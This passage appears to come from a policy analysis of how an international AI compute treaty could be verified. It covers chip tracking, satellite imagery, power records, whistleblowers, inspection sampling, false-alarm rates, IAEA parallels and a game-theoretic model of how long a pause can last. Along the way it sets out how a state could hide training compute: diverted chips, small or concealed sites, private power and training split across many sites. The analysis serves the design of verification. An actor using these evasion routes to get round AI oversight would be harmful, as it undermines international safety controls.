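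Counting chips at TSMC would miss chips made in China. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, the United States and China order chip companies to supply only licensed customers. The order covers their chip designers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the factories the two governments influence, including TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC. Auditors and inspectors check compliance. Inspectors' access to SMIC becomes more important as China replaces imported chips with its own.

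After delivery, inspectors have to confirm that the chips stay in place, using the same counts and cameras as at any declared site. Scher and Thiergart also consider chips whose location can be verified remotely.

Tracking works at low training thresholds as well as high ones, because inspectors follow every chip individually. Theft is a bigger problem at a low threshold, since a violator who needs 320 chips can steal them from a few shipments. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret chip factory infeasible today because chip plants are so large and complex. One might become possible if simpler chips were eventually enough for a violation, but they expect it would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

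### Chips sold before the agreement

Tracking chips from the factory cannot locate those that companies sold before the tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

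Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the chips, or about three million. Inspectors could probably find more, because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites that it could confirm from public sources. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is in large data centers that states could declare. The two figures are compatible because a large data center can be missing from a public catalog.

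Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could identify the owners of many of the remaining chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very high, since one million H100s could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, three times the highest ban line in any of the proposals.

A sales record also identifies only the buyer, who may have passed the chips on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

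Those smuggled chips would not necessarily stay hidden under a treaty, because China could declare them if it joined. But the estimate suggests that sales records can miss many chips, since the United States was trying to prevent these sales and still lost track of enough chips for a run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

Customs and bank records could fill some of the gaps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared data centers need. It points to Blue Lantern, a program in which American officials check arms exports before and after shipment. But shell companies can disguise purchases, and customs data do not cover chips made domestically or imported years earlier.

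Governments can start keeping records of chips before there is a treaty. IFP recommends that the US export control office track sales of American chips. Starting early would help because the stock is growing quickly. Plan A assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If that is roughly right, most of the chips a treaty would then have to cover do not exist yet, and governments could record them as they are made. Older, untraced chips would make up a much smaller share of the total, but they could still train a model above a fixed ban line.

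### What satellite images show

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building with 10,000 H100s has to remove about 10 megawatts of heat. The cooling equipment is often the best evidence that a building is a data center.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes other features that analysts can recognize in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better, including very large halls with flat roofs, rows of backup generators, and electrical substations. A warehouse may be just as big, but usually has only trucks and loading areas around its edges. Because the chips are indoors, analysts can only roughly estimate a site's capacity.

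Satellites can photograph a state's territory without its permission, and repeated images can reveal a large site while it is still under construction. The report compared images of two projects, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. Inspectors could check a state's declarations the same way.

Searching a whole country is harder than checking a known site. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all of China's roughly 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost around $144 million. Governments with their own satellites would not pay that price, but people or software would still have to examine all the images.

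Koopmanschap and Barten analyzed how the visible evidence disappears as a site gets smaller.

| Size of site | Typical cooling | How it compares with ordinary buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Unusual, because only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
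| 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | Small outdoor units beside a 12-meter container | Similar to the air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings |

They conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts when nobody is hiding them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The 10-megawatt figure is consistent with their analysis of cooling equipment, but the direct evidence for it comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognize data centers, and it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all four sites below 10 megawatts, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

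Four misses are too few to establish how often the method fails. A classifier that finds half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The classifier also missed no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts in the sample, so detection could start to fail well below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

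Other analysts are more cautious about medium-sized sites. The Federation of American Scientists' report focuses on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centers and lack the usual features. It also mentions that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in 2024 that satellite images would help much in tracking the spread of computing power.

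Deliberate concealment makes detection less reliable. Wasil and colleagues list underground construction and releasing heat into a large body of water as ways to evade remote sensing. They consider infrared images especially promising for detecting disguised buildings, because heat is hard to mask. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are actively concealed, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain.

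### What power records show

A data center draws power almost constantly, while most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night, so a large, flat load in a utility's records is a reason to look more closely. Inspectors who know a site's power use can also estimate the most computing it could have done. At 1 kilowatt per H100, a site that drew 10 megawatts for 90 days could have performed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

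Many other businesses have flat loads, including smelters, chemical plants, paper mills and cold-storage warehouses that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average is 75 megawatts per mine, enough to power 75,000 H100s.

The number of sites to check also rises quickly as data center size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit all the large ones, but to find data centers as small as 0.1 megawatts they would also have to consider millions of ordinary commercial buildings.

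Inspectors need the utility's cooperation to see its records. Wasil and colleagues nevertheless include energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without the suspect's consent, because spies could obtain data from the grid. Either way, the records would not show a site that generates its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power could make such sites seem normal.

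Still, a site that avoids one detection method can be exposed by another. A data center that runs on its own gas turbines can avoid a suspicious electricity bill, but turbines that large have exhaust stacks that analysts can recognize from above. A data center in an ordinary-looking building is harder to spot from above, but its electricity bill may give it away.

### People who know and inspectors at the door

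Whistleblowers can reveal a site that no sensor would notice. If each person who knows about a site has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 99 percent with 500 people but only 18 percent with 20. Small sites need fewer people, so they are harder to detect this way too. A government would presumably choose staff who were less likely than average to talk, and could watch them closely.

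Rewards and protection might raise the chance that someone comes forward. Wasil and colleagues cite an American program that pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three informants received $83 million. An informant who accuses a government might have to leave the country, so a treaty organization would need to offer protection as well as money. Governments can also stop employees from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Unlike a tip from a defector, these interviews require the suspected state's consent.

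Signals intelligence is of limited use against a hidden training run because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building, and the operator can disconnect the site from all outside networks. IFP still recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other governments' cooperation.

A challenge inspection lets inspectors enter a suspected building at short notice. It is the most direct way to find out what the building contains, and six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include it. The suspected state has to agree to such inspections when it joins the treaty and let the inspectors in when they arrive.

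Inspectors also need to know which site to visit. If they visited 100 randomly chosen data centers above 0.1 megawatts in a year, they would have at most a 1 percent chance of reaching a particular site that year, even if it were on a list of data centers. Challenge inspections work better for following up on a satellite image, an unusual electricity bill or a tip.

If the treaty requires states to declare all large stocks of AI chips, inspectors who find an undeclared stock have found a breach, whether the treaty sets up a monopoly or a cap. If it only requires states to report training runs, having undeclared chips is not in itself a breach, and inspectors must also establish what the chips were used for.

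| Method | What it can reveal | Whose consent it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings with distinctive equipment or heat | Nobody's | Small or underground sites |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | The state that controls the airspace | A refusal to allow flights |
| Power records | Large, constant loads | The utility's, unless spies obtain the data | Private power supplies, similar industries |
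| Customs and bank records | Unusual purchases and shipments | The governments and banks that hold the records | Shell companies, local or older chips |
| Whistleblowers | Sites of any size | Only the informant's | Small, loyal or isolated staffs |
| Seismic and acoustic sensors | Machinery at a suspected site, even underground | Usually that of whoever controls the nearby land | Vibration damping |
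| Challenge inspections | The contents of a known building | The suspected state's | A missing address, delay or refusal |

### Comparing hidden sites with the training thresholds

According to the earlier chip formula, a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs a site large enough that inspectors may be able to see it, but a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP does not.

| Training run in 90 days | Site needed | Prospects without concealment | Prospects with concealment |
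|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 H100s, 0.3 MW | Looks like an ordinary building | Would need a tip or a chip record |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 H100s, 3 MW | Probably missed by satellites | Would need a tip or a chip record |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 H100s, 32 MW | Mostly detectable | Inspectors cannot exclude it |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 H100s, 320 MW | Detectable | Very difficult to hide |

A violator could make the run in the third row much harder to detect by taking a year instead of 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 8,000 H100s, drawing 8 megawatts. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent of peak speed, it would need only about 3,200 H100s, drawing about 3 megawatts, the size of the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. Newer chips also do more computing with the same power, so larger runs fit in smaller buildings.

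Satellites therefore offer limited support for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and almost none for MIRI's 10^24. A government that wanted the lower threshold would have to rely on chip records, informants and luck in choosing which sites to inspect.

At the same threshold, hidden sites of equal size are equally hard to see from above under a monopoly or a cap. But a secret project is easier to conceal under a cap, because national labs keep buying chips, hiring engineers and building data centers, and the project can draw on all of these without attracting much attention. Under a monopoly that consolidates chips in known facilities, a large purchase or a new data center would be suspicious. However, a lab under a cap has less need for a hidden site, because it can exceed the limit by continuing a lawful training run.

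### How much a state could divert

In a supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates how many chips China could hide in the world of Plan A. Its 80 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of the deal. The estimate assumes that China begins competently diverting chips a year before the deal starts, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation.

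Even a small percentage of a very large stock is a lot of chips. The table applies the percentages to the 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario assumes for the start of 2029. It also includes the project's median estimate, reported as 1.5 million, and the roughly 500,000 that the secret project has in one branch of the scenario.

| Hidden chips | Share of 200 million | Largest run in 90 days |
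|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 8.7 × 10^27 FLOP |

Even the smallest of these stocks could train a model with more compute than the largest runs of late 2025 used. Plan A's tracking would fail to enforce any of the lower ban lines.

Plan A depends on the secret project being slow compared with the lawful ones, not on keeping it below a fixed limit. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which is 200 times as much as a secret project with 500,000 would have. A contributor to the plan thought it very likely that the United States would eventually discover a project of that size, though the team was less sure. The median estimate of 1.5 million does not account for later detection.

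One reader objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be enough to develop superintelligence, no matter how much computing power everyone else had. The reader also asked what would stop the secret project from rediscovering algorithms that the lawful labs had agreed not to use. The team gave part of the answer in an exchange with another reader: a secret project can benefit from lawful labs' discoveries if they leak, but not from their chips. Plan A therefore lets lawful labs advance mainly by adding chips and tries to hold back new algorithms. This approach addresses leaks, but not the possibility that the hidden chips are already enough.

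The argument about relative speed applies to a monopoly only if the international lab keeps advancing. Under a general halt like MIRI's, no lawful project would stay ahead of a secret one.

The estimate also assumes much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the 20.2 million chips in its global count, if each chip counts as one H100. That is more than twice the 1.4 percent at the top of Plan A's interval. The comparison is rough, because the smuggling took place over a longer period and many of the chips may be in data centers that China would declare. Still, 1.4 percent looks optimistic as an upper figure unless governments tighten chip tracking well before they sign. The AI Futures Project says its team disagreed about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

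### Training spread over many small sites

A violator could also split the training among many small sites instead of building one large one. Each site would look like an ordinary building, so satellite images and power records would be of little help.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized training run so far has reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. The article also reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which not even a government could arrange in secret.

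Those figures are reassuring for a cap near the frontier but less so for a ban with a low compute threshold. For the largest runs of late 2025, 0.1 percent of the compute is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half of MIRI's limit for new models and five times its limit for further training of existing ones.

The main countermeasure is to control the chips instead of looking for the buildings. MIRI's limits on unmonitored clusters are meant to do this. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 2,000 unregistered clusters of 16 H100s, even with no loss of efficiency, but a run of 10^24 would need only about 20. Sales records that covered small purchases could reveal that one buyer made many of them. Using more sites also involves more people who might reveal the project.

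The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would probably restrict research into better methods for training over slow connections. These restrictions would be harder to maintain under coexistence, because a company with lawful data centers in several cities has good commercial reasons to develop the same methods.

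## How many missed violations and false alarms each regime can bear

Inspectors cannot check everything and their tests are imperfect, so they will miss some violations and wrongly suspect some lawful operators (false alarms). A stricter test usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The number of each that a treaty can tolerate depends on how much harm a missed violation does and how long other states have to counter it.

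### The odds of visiting the right site

Suppose inspectors visit n of N declared sites, chosen at random, and d of the N sites are in breach. The chance that they visit at least one site in breach is:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N, so the fraction is the chance that every chosen site is compliant. If one site in 1,000 is in breach, inspectors who visit 100 sites have a 10 percent chance of reaching it. If ten are in breach, the chance of reaching at least one is about 65 percent.

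Repeating the visits improves the odds slowly. If inspectors draw a new random 100 sites every month, they have a 72 percent chance of reaching a single violator within a year, but only 27 percent within the three months that a training run might take. A visit after the run has ended is still useful if evidence remains. The operator would still have to produce its stored records, but it could have removed any extra cables between racks.

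Inspectors who visit the violator can still miss the breach. If they detect it 90 percent of the time, the chance of catching the single violator in one round falls from 10 percent to 9 percent.

### Why most alarms can be false

Inspectors who receive an alarm need to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the quality of the test and on how rare violations are:

chance that an alarm is right = s × v / (s × v + f × (1 − v))

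Here s is the share of breaches the test catches (its sensitivity), v is the share of sites in breach, and f is the share of innocent sites that set off an alarm. The table assumes 1,000 sites and a sensitivity of 90 percent. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per round | Alarm is right if one site is in breach | Alarm is right if ten sites are in breach |
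|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

With a 1 percent false-alarm rate and one violator, about 11 sites set off alarms, and ten of them are innocent. Only the test's false-alarm rate changes between rows in the last two columns. An inspectorate that improved only its sensitivity would gain little, because raising it from 90 to 100 percent would lift the share of alarms that come from a violator from 8 percent to 9.

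A second test helps much more. If inspectors retest every site that set off an alarm, and the second result is independent of the first, 89 percent of the sites that fail both tests are in breach. However, inspectors then catch only 81 percent of breaches. Independence is also hard to achieve. If an honest lab's unusual software causes a false alarm on a power meter, it will cause another the next day, so the second test has to use a different kind of evidence.

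### When a ban has the lower false-alarm rate

A ban that switches the chips off probably belongs in the bottom row of the table and a cap in the top one, because a cap allows so much activity that looks like a violation. The IAEA distinguishes attributes tests, which have a yes-or-no answer, from variables tests, which measure a quantity. Checking a seal for signs of tampering is an attributes test. So is checking whether a rack has power, and innocent sites would seldom fail that check.

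Compute accounting under a cap is a variables test, so inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy to ignore. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which together perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of peak, and its accounts have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1 percent.

| False-alarm rate | Discrepancy that sets off an alarm | Smallest excess caught 90% of the time |
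|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 standard deviations | 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 0.01% | 3.7 standard deviations | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold makes the smallest detectable excess only about 40 percent larger, which inspectors enforcing a cap of 10^26 FLOP could easily accept. This assumes that errors follow the normal bell curve, in which large errors are very rare. Large errors may be more common where there are disputes about how efficiently a job ran.

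Under a ban that allows inference, the number of false alarms depends on how many checks inspectors need. The earlier replay formula gives about 38,000 replays to find a disguised run of 10^24 FLOP among a year's records from one million chips, and 380 to find a run of 10^26. Suppose that one honest record in 10,000 fails its replay because of rounding (again an invented rate). Inspectors enforcing the lower limit would expect about four false alarms per sweep, while those looking for the larger run would have only a 4 percent chance of even one.

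The number of false alarms also depends on how much lawful training happens close to the limit. National labs under a cap have a strong incentive to train right up to it, so small measurement errors can make a lawful run look like a breach. A ban would produce fewer of these false alarms if hardly anyone trained models just below its threshold. But MIRI's draft allows monitored training right up to the threshold, so its inspectors would probably face borderline cases too.

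False alarms may do more damage under a ban than under a cap. An operator accused of exceeding a cap can often explain the discrepancy, and the dispute is over an amount. Under a ban, the accusation is that a state has a secret frontier program, and other governments may want to revive their own programs before inspectors have finished checking. A ban therefore probably needs a lower false-alarm rate than a cap to be equally stable.

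### Detection goals for plutonium and for compute

The working targets that the IAEA has to set for nuclear inspectors combine a quantity, a time and a probability. The agency seeks credible assurance that states are keeping their commitments and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. These figures allow for losses during manufacturing.

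The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. These "conversion times" assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary facilities. Inspectors use them to decide how quickly they need to detect a diversion, so material closer to a weapon requires faster detection.

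The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent. It generally sets the false-alarm probability in its accounting tests at around 1 percent, to limit the number of false leads its inspectors have to follow. It estimates the number of items to check with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of missing the violation, and D is the smallest number of items the violator must tamper with to obtain the quantity of concern. Inspectors can check fewer items when D is large, because a violator who has to tamper with many items is easier to catch.

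A compute treaty could use the same formula. Suppose a country has 1,000 declared sites, each with 10,000 H100s. One site performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

| Run that inspectors must catch | Sites a violator needs | Visits for a 20% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 | 55 | 160 | 438 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 33 | 7 | 21 | 68 |

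Enforcing a high limit by random visits takes far fewer visits than enforcing a low one. For a 90 percent chance of reaching a site in breach, inspectors would need 68 visits if the limit were 10^27 FLOP, but would have to visit nearly every site if it were 10^25 FLOP.

The figures assume that the violator takes over each chosen site completely and that inspectors who visit it always notice. A violator might instead use a tenth of the capacity at ten times as many sites. Inspectors would then be more likely to visit one of those sites, but the breach would be harder to recognize. The IAEA faces the same problem, so it uses quick checks to detect when nearly all the material in a container is missing and precise measurements to detect when a few percent is missing.

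### Choosing the quantity and the deadline

Under a monopoly, the natural equivalent of a significant quantity is the ban line. Under a cap, it is the excess over the cap that the parties consider dangerous, which might be 10 percent or 100 percent. A reporting duty has no forbidden quantity, so the parties would have to decide how large an undeclared run they could tolerate.

The compute needed for a given capability falls each year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. At the slowest rate discussed earlier, the treaty's compute threshold would fall 3-fold each year, as if 8 kilograms of plutonium became 2.7 kilograms a year later. Inspectors would have to recalculate their sample sizes every time the parties lowered the threshold.

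Compute is also harder to recount than nuclear material. Inspectors who doubt a nuclear record can often weigh the material again, but after a chip has run, only the records and the resulting model weights remain. A violator can still build up a large training run in small pieces, because training can stop and resume from saved weights. The IAEA calls the nuclear version "protracted diversion", in which a state removes small amounts over a long period until they add up to a significant quantity.

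The equivalent of conversion time is how long chips take to reach the limit. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the times are as follows.

| Limit | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |

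These times leave out preparation, such as reconnecting racks or collecting data, and assume that all the chips can work efficiently on one run. Even so, periodic visits to large working data centers could not verify a ban line of 10^24 FLOP, because a site with 100,000 H100s could cross it overnight. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring or physical limits on the hardware that lengthened such a run from hours to months.

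A lab training at its cap can exceed it immediately, but a serious excess takes longer. If its chips took 90 days to reach the cap, they need another 90 to reach twice the cap. Monthly checks would give inspectors two or three chances to notice, provided they could tell that the second 90 days of training continued the same run.

A state that crosses a limit still has to do something with the model before the danger becomes irreversible, and other states may be able to respond in the meantime. A compute treaty's detection goal should therefore be based on how long a response would take, and the inspection schedule should be set to meet that goal.

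### What a missed violation buys

Under a cap, a violator who escapes detection has a larger model than its lawful rivals. At the 3-fold yearly rate, a run twice the size of the cap is equivalent to about 7.6 months of algorithmic progress, and a run ten times the size to about two years.

Under a ban with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would put the violator about four years ahead of every other national lab on the same measure. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same run would be lawful and give no advantage. States that give up frontier training therefore have more to lose from a missed violation, unless the international lab is far enough ahead to offset the violator's lead.

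A member of the Plan A team made a similar argument about hidden chips. A reader had proposed destroying a large part of the world's AI chips and the factories and machines that produce them, expecting this to be much easier to enforce than restrictions on algorithms. The team member thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage while lawful labs had vast numbers of them, and might gain a great deal if states had dismantled the rest.

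In the team member's example, the world has learned to live without advanced chips by 2040, and talks about restarting AI drag on without agreement. Meanwhile, the secret project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from fully automating AI research. The team member thought it was not obvious how such a case would turn out. Still, in replies to readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the team called its own shutdown option, Plan S, a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

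Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so the argument needs one correction before it applies to an international lab. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips double the speed. The table applies that assumption to 100,000 hidden H100s. Its first row uses Plan A's figure for the start of 2029.

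| Lawful chips doing frontier research | Multiple of the hidden chips | Multiple of the hidden project's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1,000 | 32 |
| 10 million | 100 | 10 |
| 1 million | 10 | 3 |
| None | 0 | Only the hidden project advances |

### A lab that keeps advancing

Under a monopoly, only the international lab's research chips belong in the first column. National data centers might hold a hundred million more, but if those chips only serve users, they don't help keep the lawful frontier ahead. A lab with 1 million chips would advance about three times as fast as the hidden project, compared with a factor of 32 under Plan A. If the hidden project had as many chips as the covert-project estimates for Plan A, it might have more than the lab.

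Leaks from the lab would narrow the margin further. In Gan's main two-country example, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. That share follows from Gan's assumptions about how quickly the follower can catch up, and nobody has measured it directly. If the leader has stopped, halving the leakage rate extends the time the follower needs to catch up from 12 months to 14.9.

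In this model, a leader can stay ahead by devoting only about 0.86 percent of its compute to capability research, because the follower's research is so weak. But at that pace the lead shrinks almost to nothing, which leaves no time to respond to anything the follower does. An international lab that wanted a useful margin would have to advance considerably faster.

Staying ahead protects the parties only against some dangers. A strong lead helps against a rival that would use AI to dominate them, but a hidden project that is behind could still lose control of an AI system and cause a disaster. In Gan's simulations of a 24-month pause by both countries, the probability of catastrophe is 7 percent if the first country to complete the later stages of AI development can also end the danger from the other, and 79 percent if it cannot. The percentages come from assumed risks, but the gap between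 them is a good reason not to treat a lead in compute as a complete defense.

### A lab that pauses

If the international lab stops advancing, the hidden project gains on it every month. The lab's chips can still limit the harm from a missed violation, because the lab could restart once inspectors discovered the breach. A general halt has no such lab, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states could use their existing chips to resume AI development if the agreement failed. If states had dismantled their chips, they would have no quick way to respond by developing AI.

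The same limitation applies to coexistence when the cap does not rise. Lawful labs might own a thousand times as many chips as the violator, but they are not allowed to use them for a larger training run, so the violator can pass them. During Plan A's pause in the late 2030s, the lawful chip stock is a reserve and no longer keeps the lawful labs ahead.

One critic of Plan A called that reserve of extra compute "dry tinder", because governments or companies could quickly redirect it to forbidden research if the rules broke down. A large lawful stock makes a hidden project less valuable, but it also lets a country that openly breaks the agreement move faster. According to the table of training times, a country that seized a million of its own declared H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in three days.

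In the same discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, another participant favored restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, and guessed that in many circumstances this would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. There would be fewer chips, but each hidden chip would count for more as algorithms improved. A further objection was that if researchers found an extremely efficient algorithm, the American and Chinese governments would both know it and could each run it in secret. An international lab would have the same problem if its member states' staff took part in its research. The treaty would then depend on each government being too afraid of the technology to use it.

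The harm from a missed violation depends partly on when the agreement begins, under either a ban or a cap. One Plan A contributor considered secret projects much more worrying if the agreement began after AI systems had started to automate AI research, because a hidden project would then start with models that could do much of its work.

### A response window that shrinks

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model in November 2026 of how long a pause can last. In the model, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to stop improving their AI systems while they continue safety research. Gan asks how long the leader has to react if the follower secretly resumes. This response window opens when the secret work begins, so inspectors must detect the breach and the leader must restart before the window closes.

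At the beginning of the pause the window is 12 months, twice the leader's original advantage. The follower advances by learning from the leader as well as by doing its own research, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. If its own research speed stays constant, the time it needs is:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × G / a)

G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. In the full model, the follower's research speeds up because installed compute doubles every six months even during the pause. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up in less time, even though the visible gap has not changed.

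| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings per month needed for deterrence | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | No |

The third column shows how intensively inspectors must look. At a rate of 0.032 findings per month, an ongoing breach would go unnoticed for about 31 months on average, but inspectors would have a 32 percent chance of detecting it within the first 12-month window. In the model, this is enough to deter a violator. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 to an open race. A cheater who faces a 32 percent chance of ending up in the race can expect 2.5 on average, no more than from complying.

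Deterring a government from cheating is a weaker goal than catching it, since a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To reach the IAEA's high detection probability of 90 percent within 12 months, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings per month.

Neither country would pay for that. Each gains 1.5 from cooperation compared with a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each finding per month, so neither will accept a rate above 0.056. This ceiling is fixed, but the rate needed to deter cheating rises as the window shrinks. It reaches the ceiling in month 18.9 of the pause, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

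If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains supportable until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a secret advance to succeed before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center, which would be cheap compared with the stakes. Gan's costs are not in dollars, so that estimate does not show how long cooperation would last under Plan A.

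### False alarms use up the window

Gan assumes that every finding is true. But inspectors who checked 1,000 sites each month with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent per inspection would expect about one false alarm a year. If a single false alarm made the other country restart its program, the agreement would probably fail within a year or two even if everyone complied.

Inspectors would therefore have to confirm an alarm before anyone acted on it, which takes time. In Gan's model, a one-month delay before the restart moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If confirming an alarm takes a month, it would shorten the agreement by about four months. A less error-prone test would help the agreement last longer even if it didn't detect more violations, because the parties could act on its results sooner.

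The dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the national values without evidence to guide them, and other reasonable choices change the result greatly. When Gan used the much higher catastrophe risks from the underlying scenario, cooperation was supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, an open race was so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart was not believable. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is the decisive loss. In the main example, the leader still finishes first after its scheduled restart, so a government that cared only about who finished first would have less reason to fear a secret advance.

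Gan also models a pause by two countries, with no international lab. Coexistence most resembles Gan's cases where the countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. National labs that all train up to the same cap would be even more alike. For countries with equal capability and compute, Gan finds that an agreement can last until month 12.4 if a secret advance needs a 12-month lead to be decisive, but cannot start if a six-month lead is enough.

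A monopoly could give the parties more time, since a state without a frontier program would start further behind the lab and with fewer chips. Growth in national computing power would still matter if the lab paused, because such growth is the main reason Gan's window shrinks. A treaty that also stopped states from adding chips would remove that cause. Gan's follower, however, resumes its whole national program. Growth in the declared stock of chips would speed up a state that took back its declared data centers, but not a small secret project with a fixed stock.

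## Bans and limits in nuclear and chemical arms control

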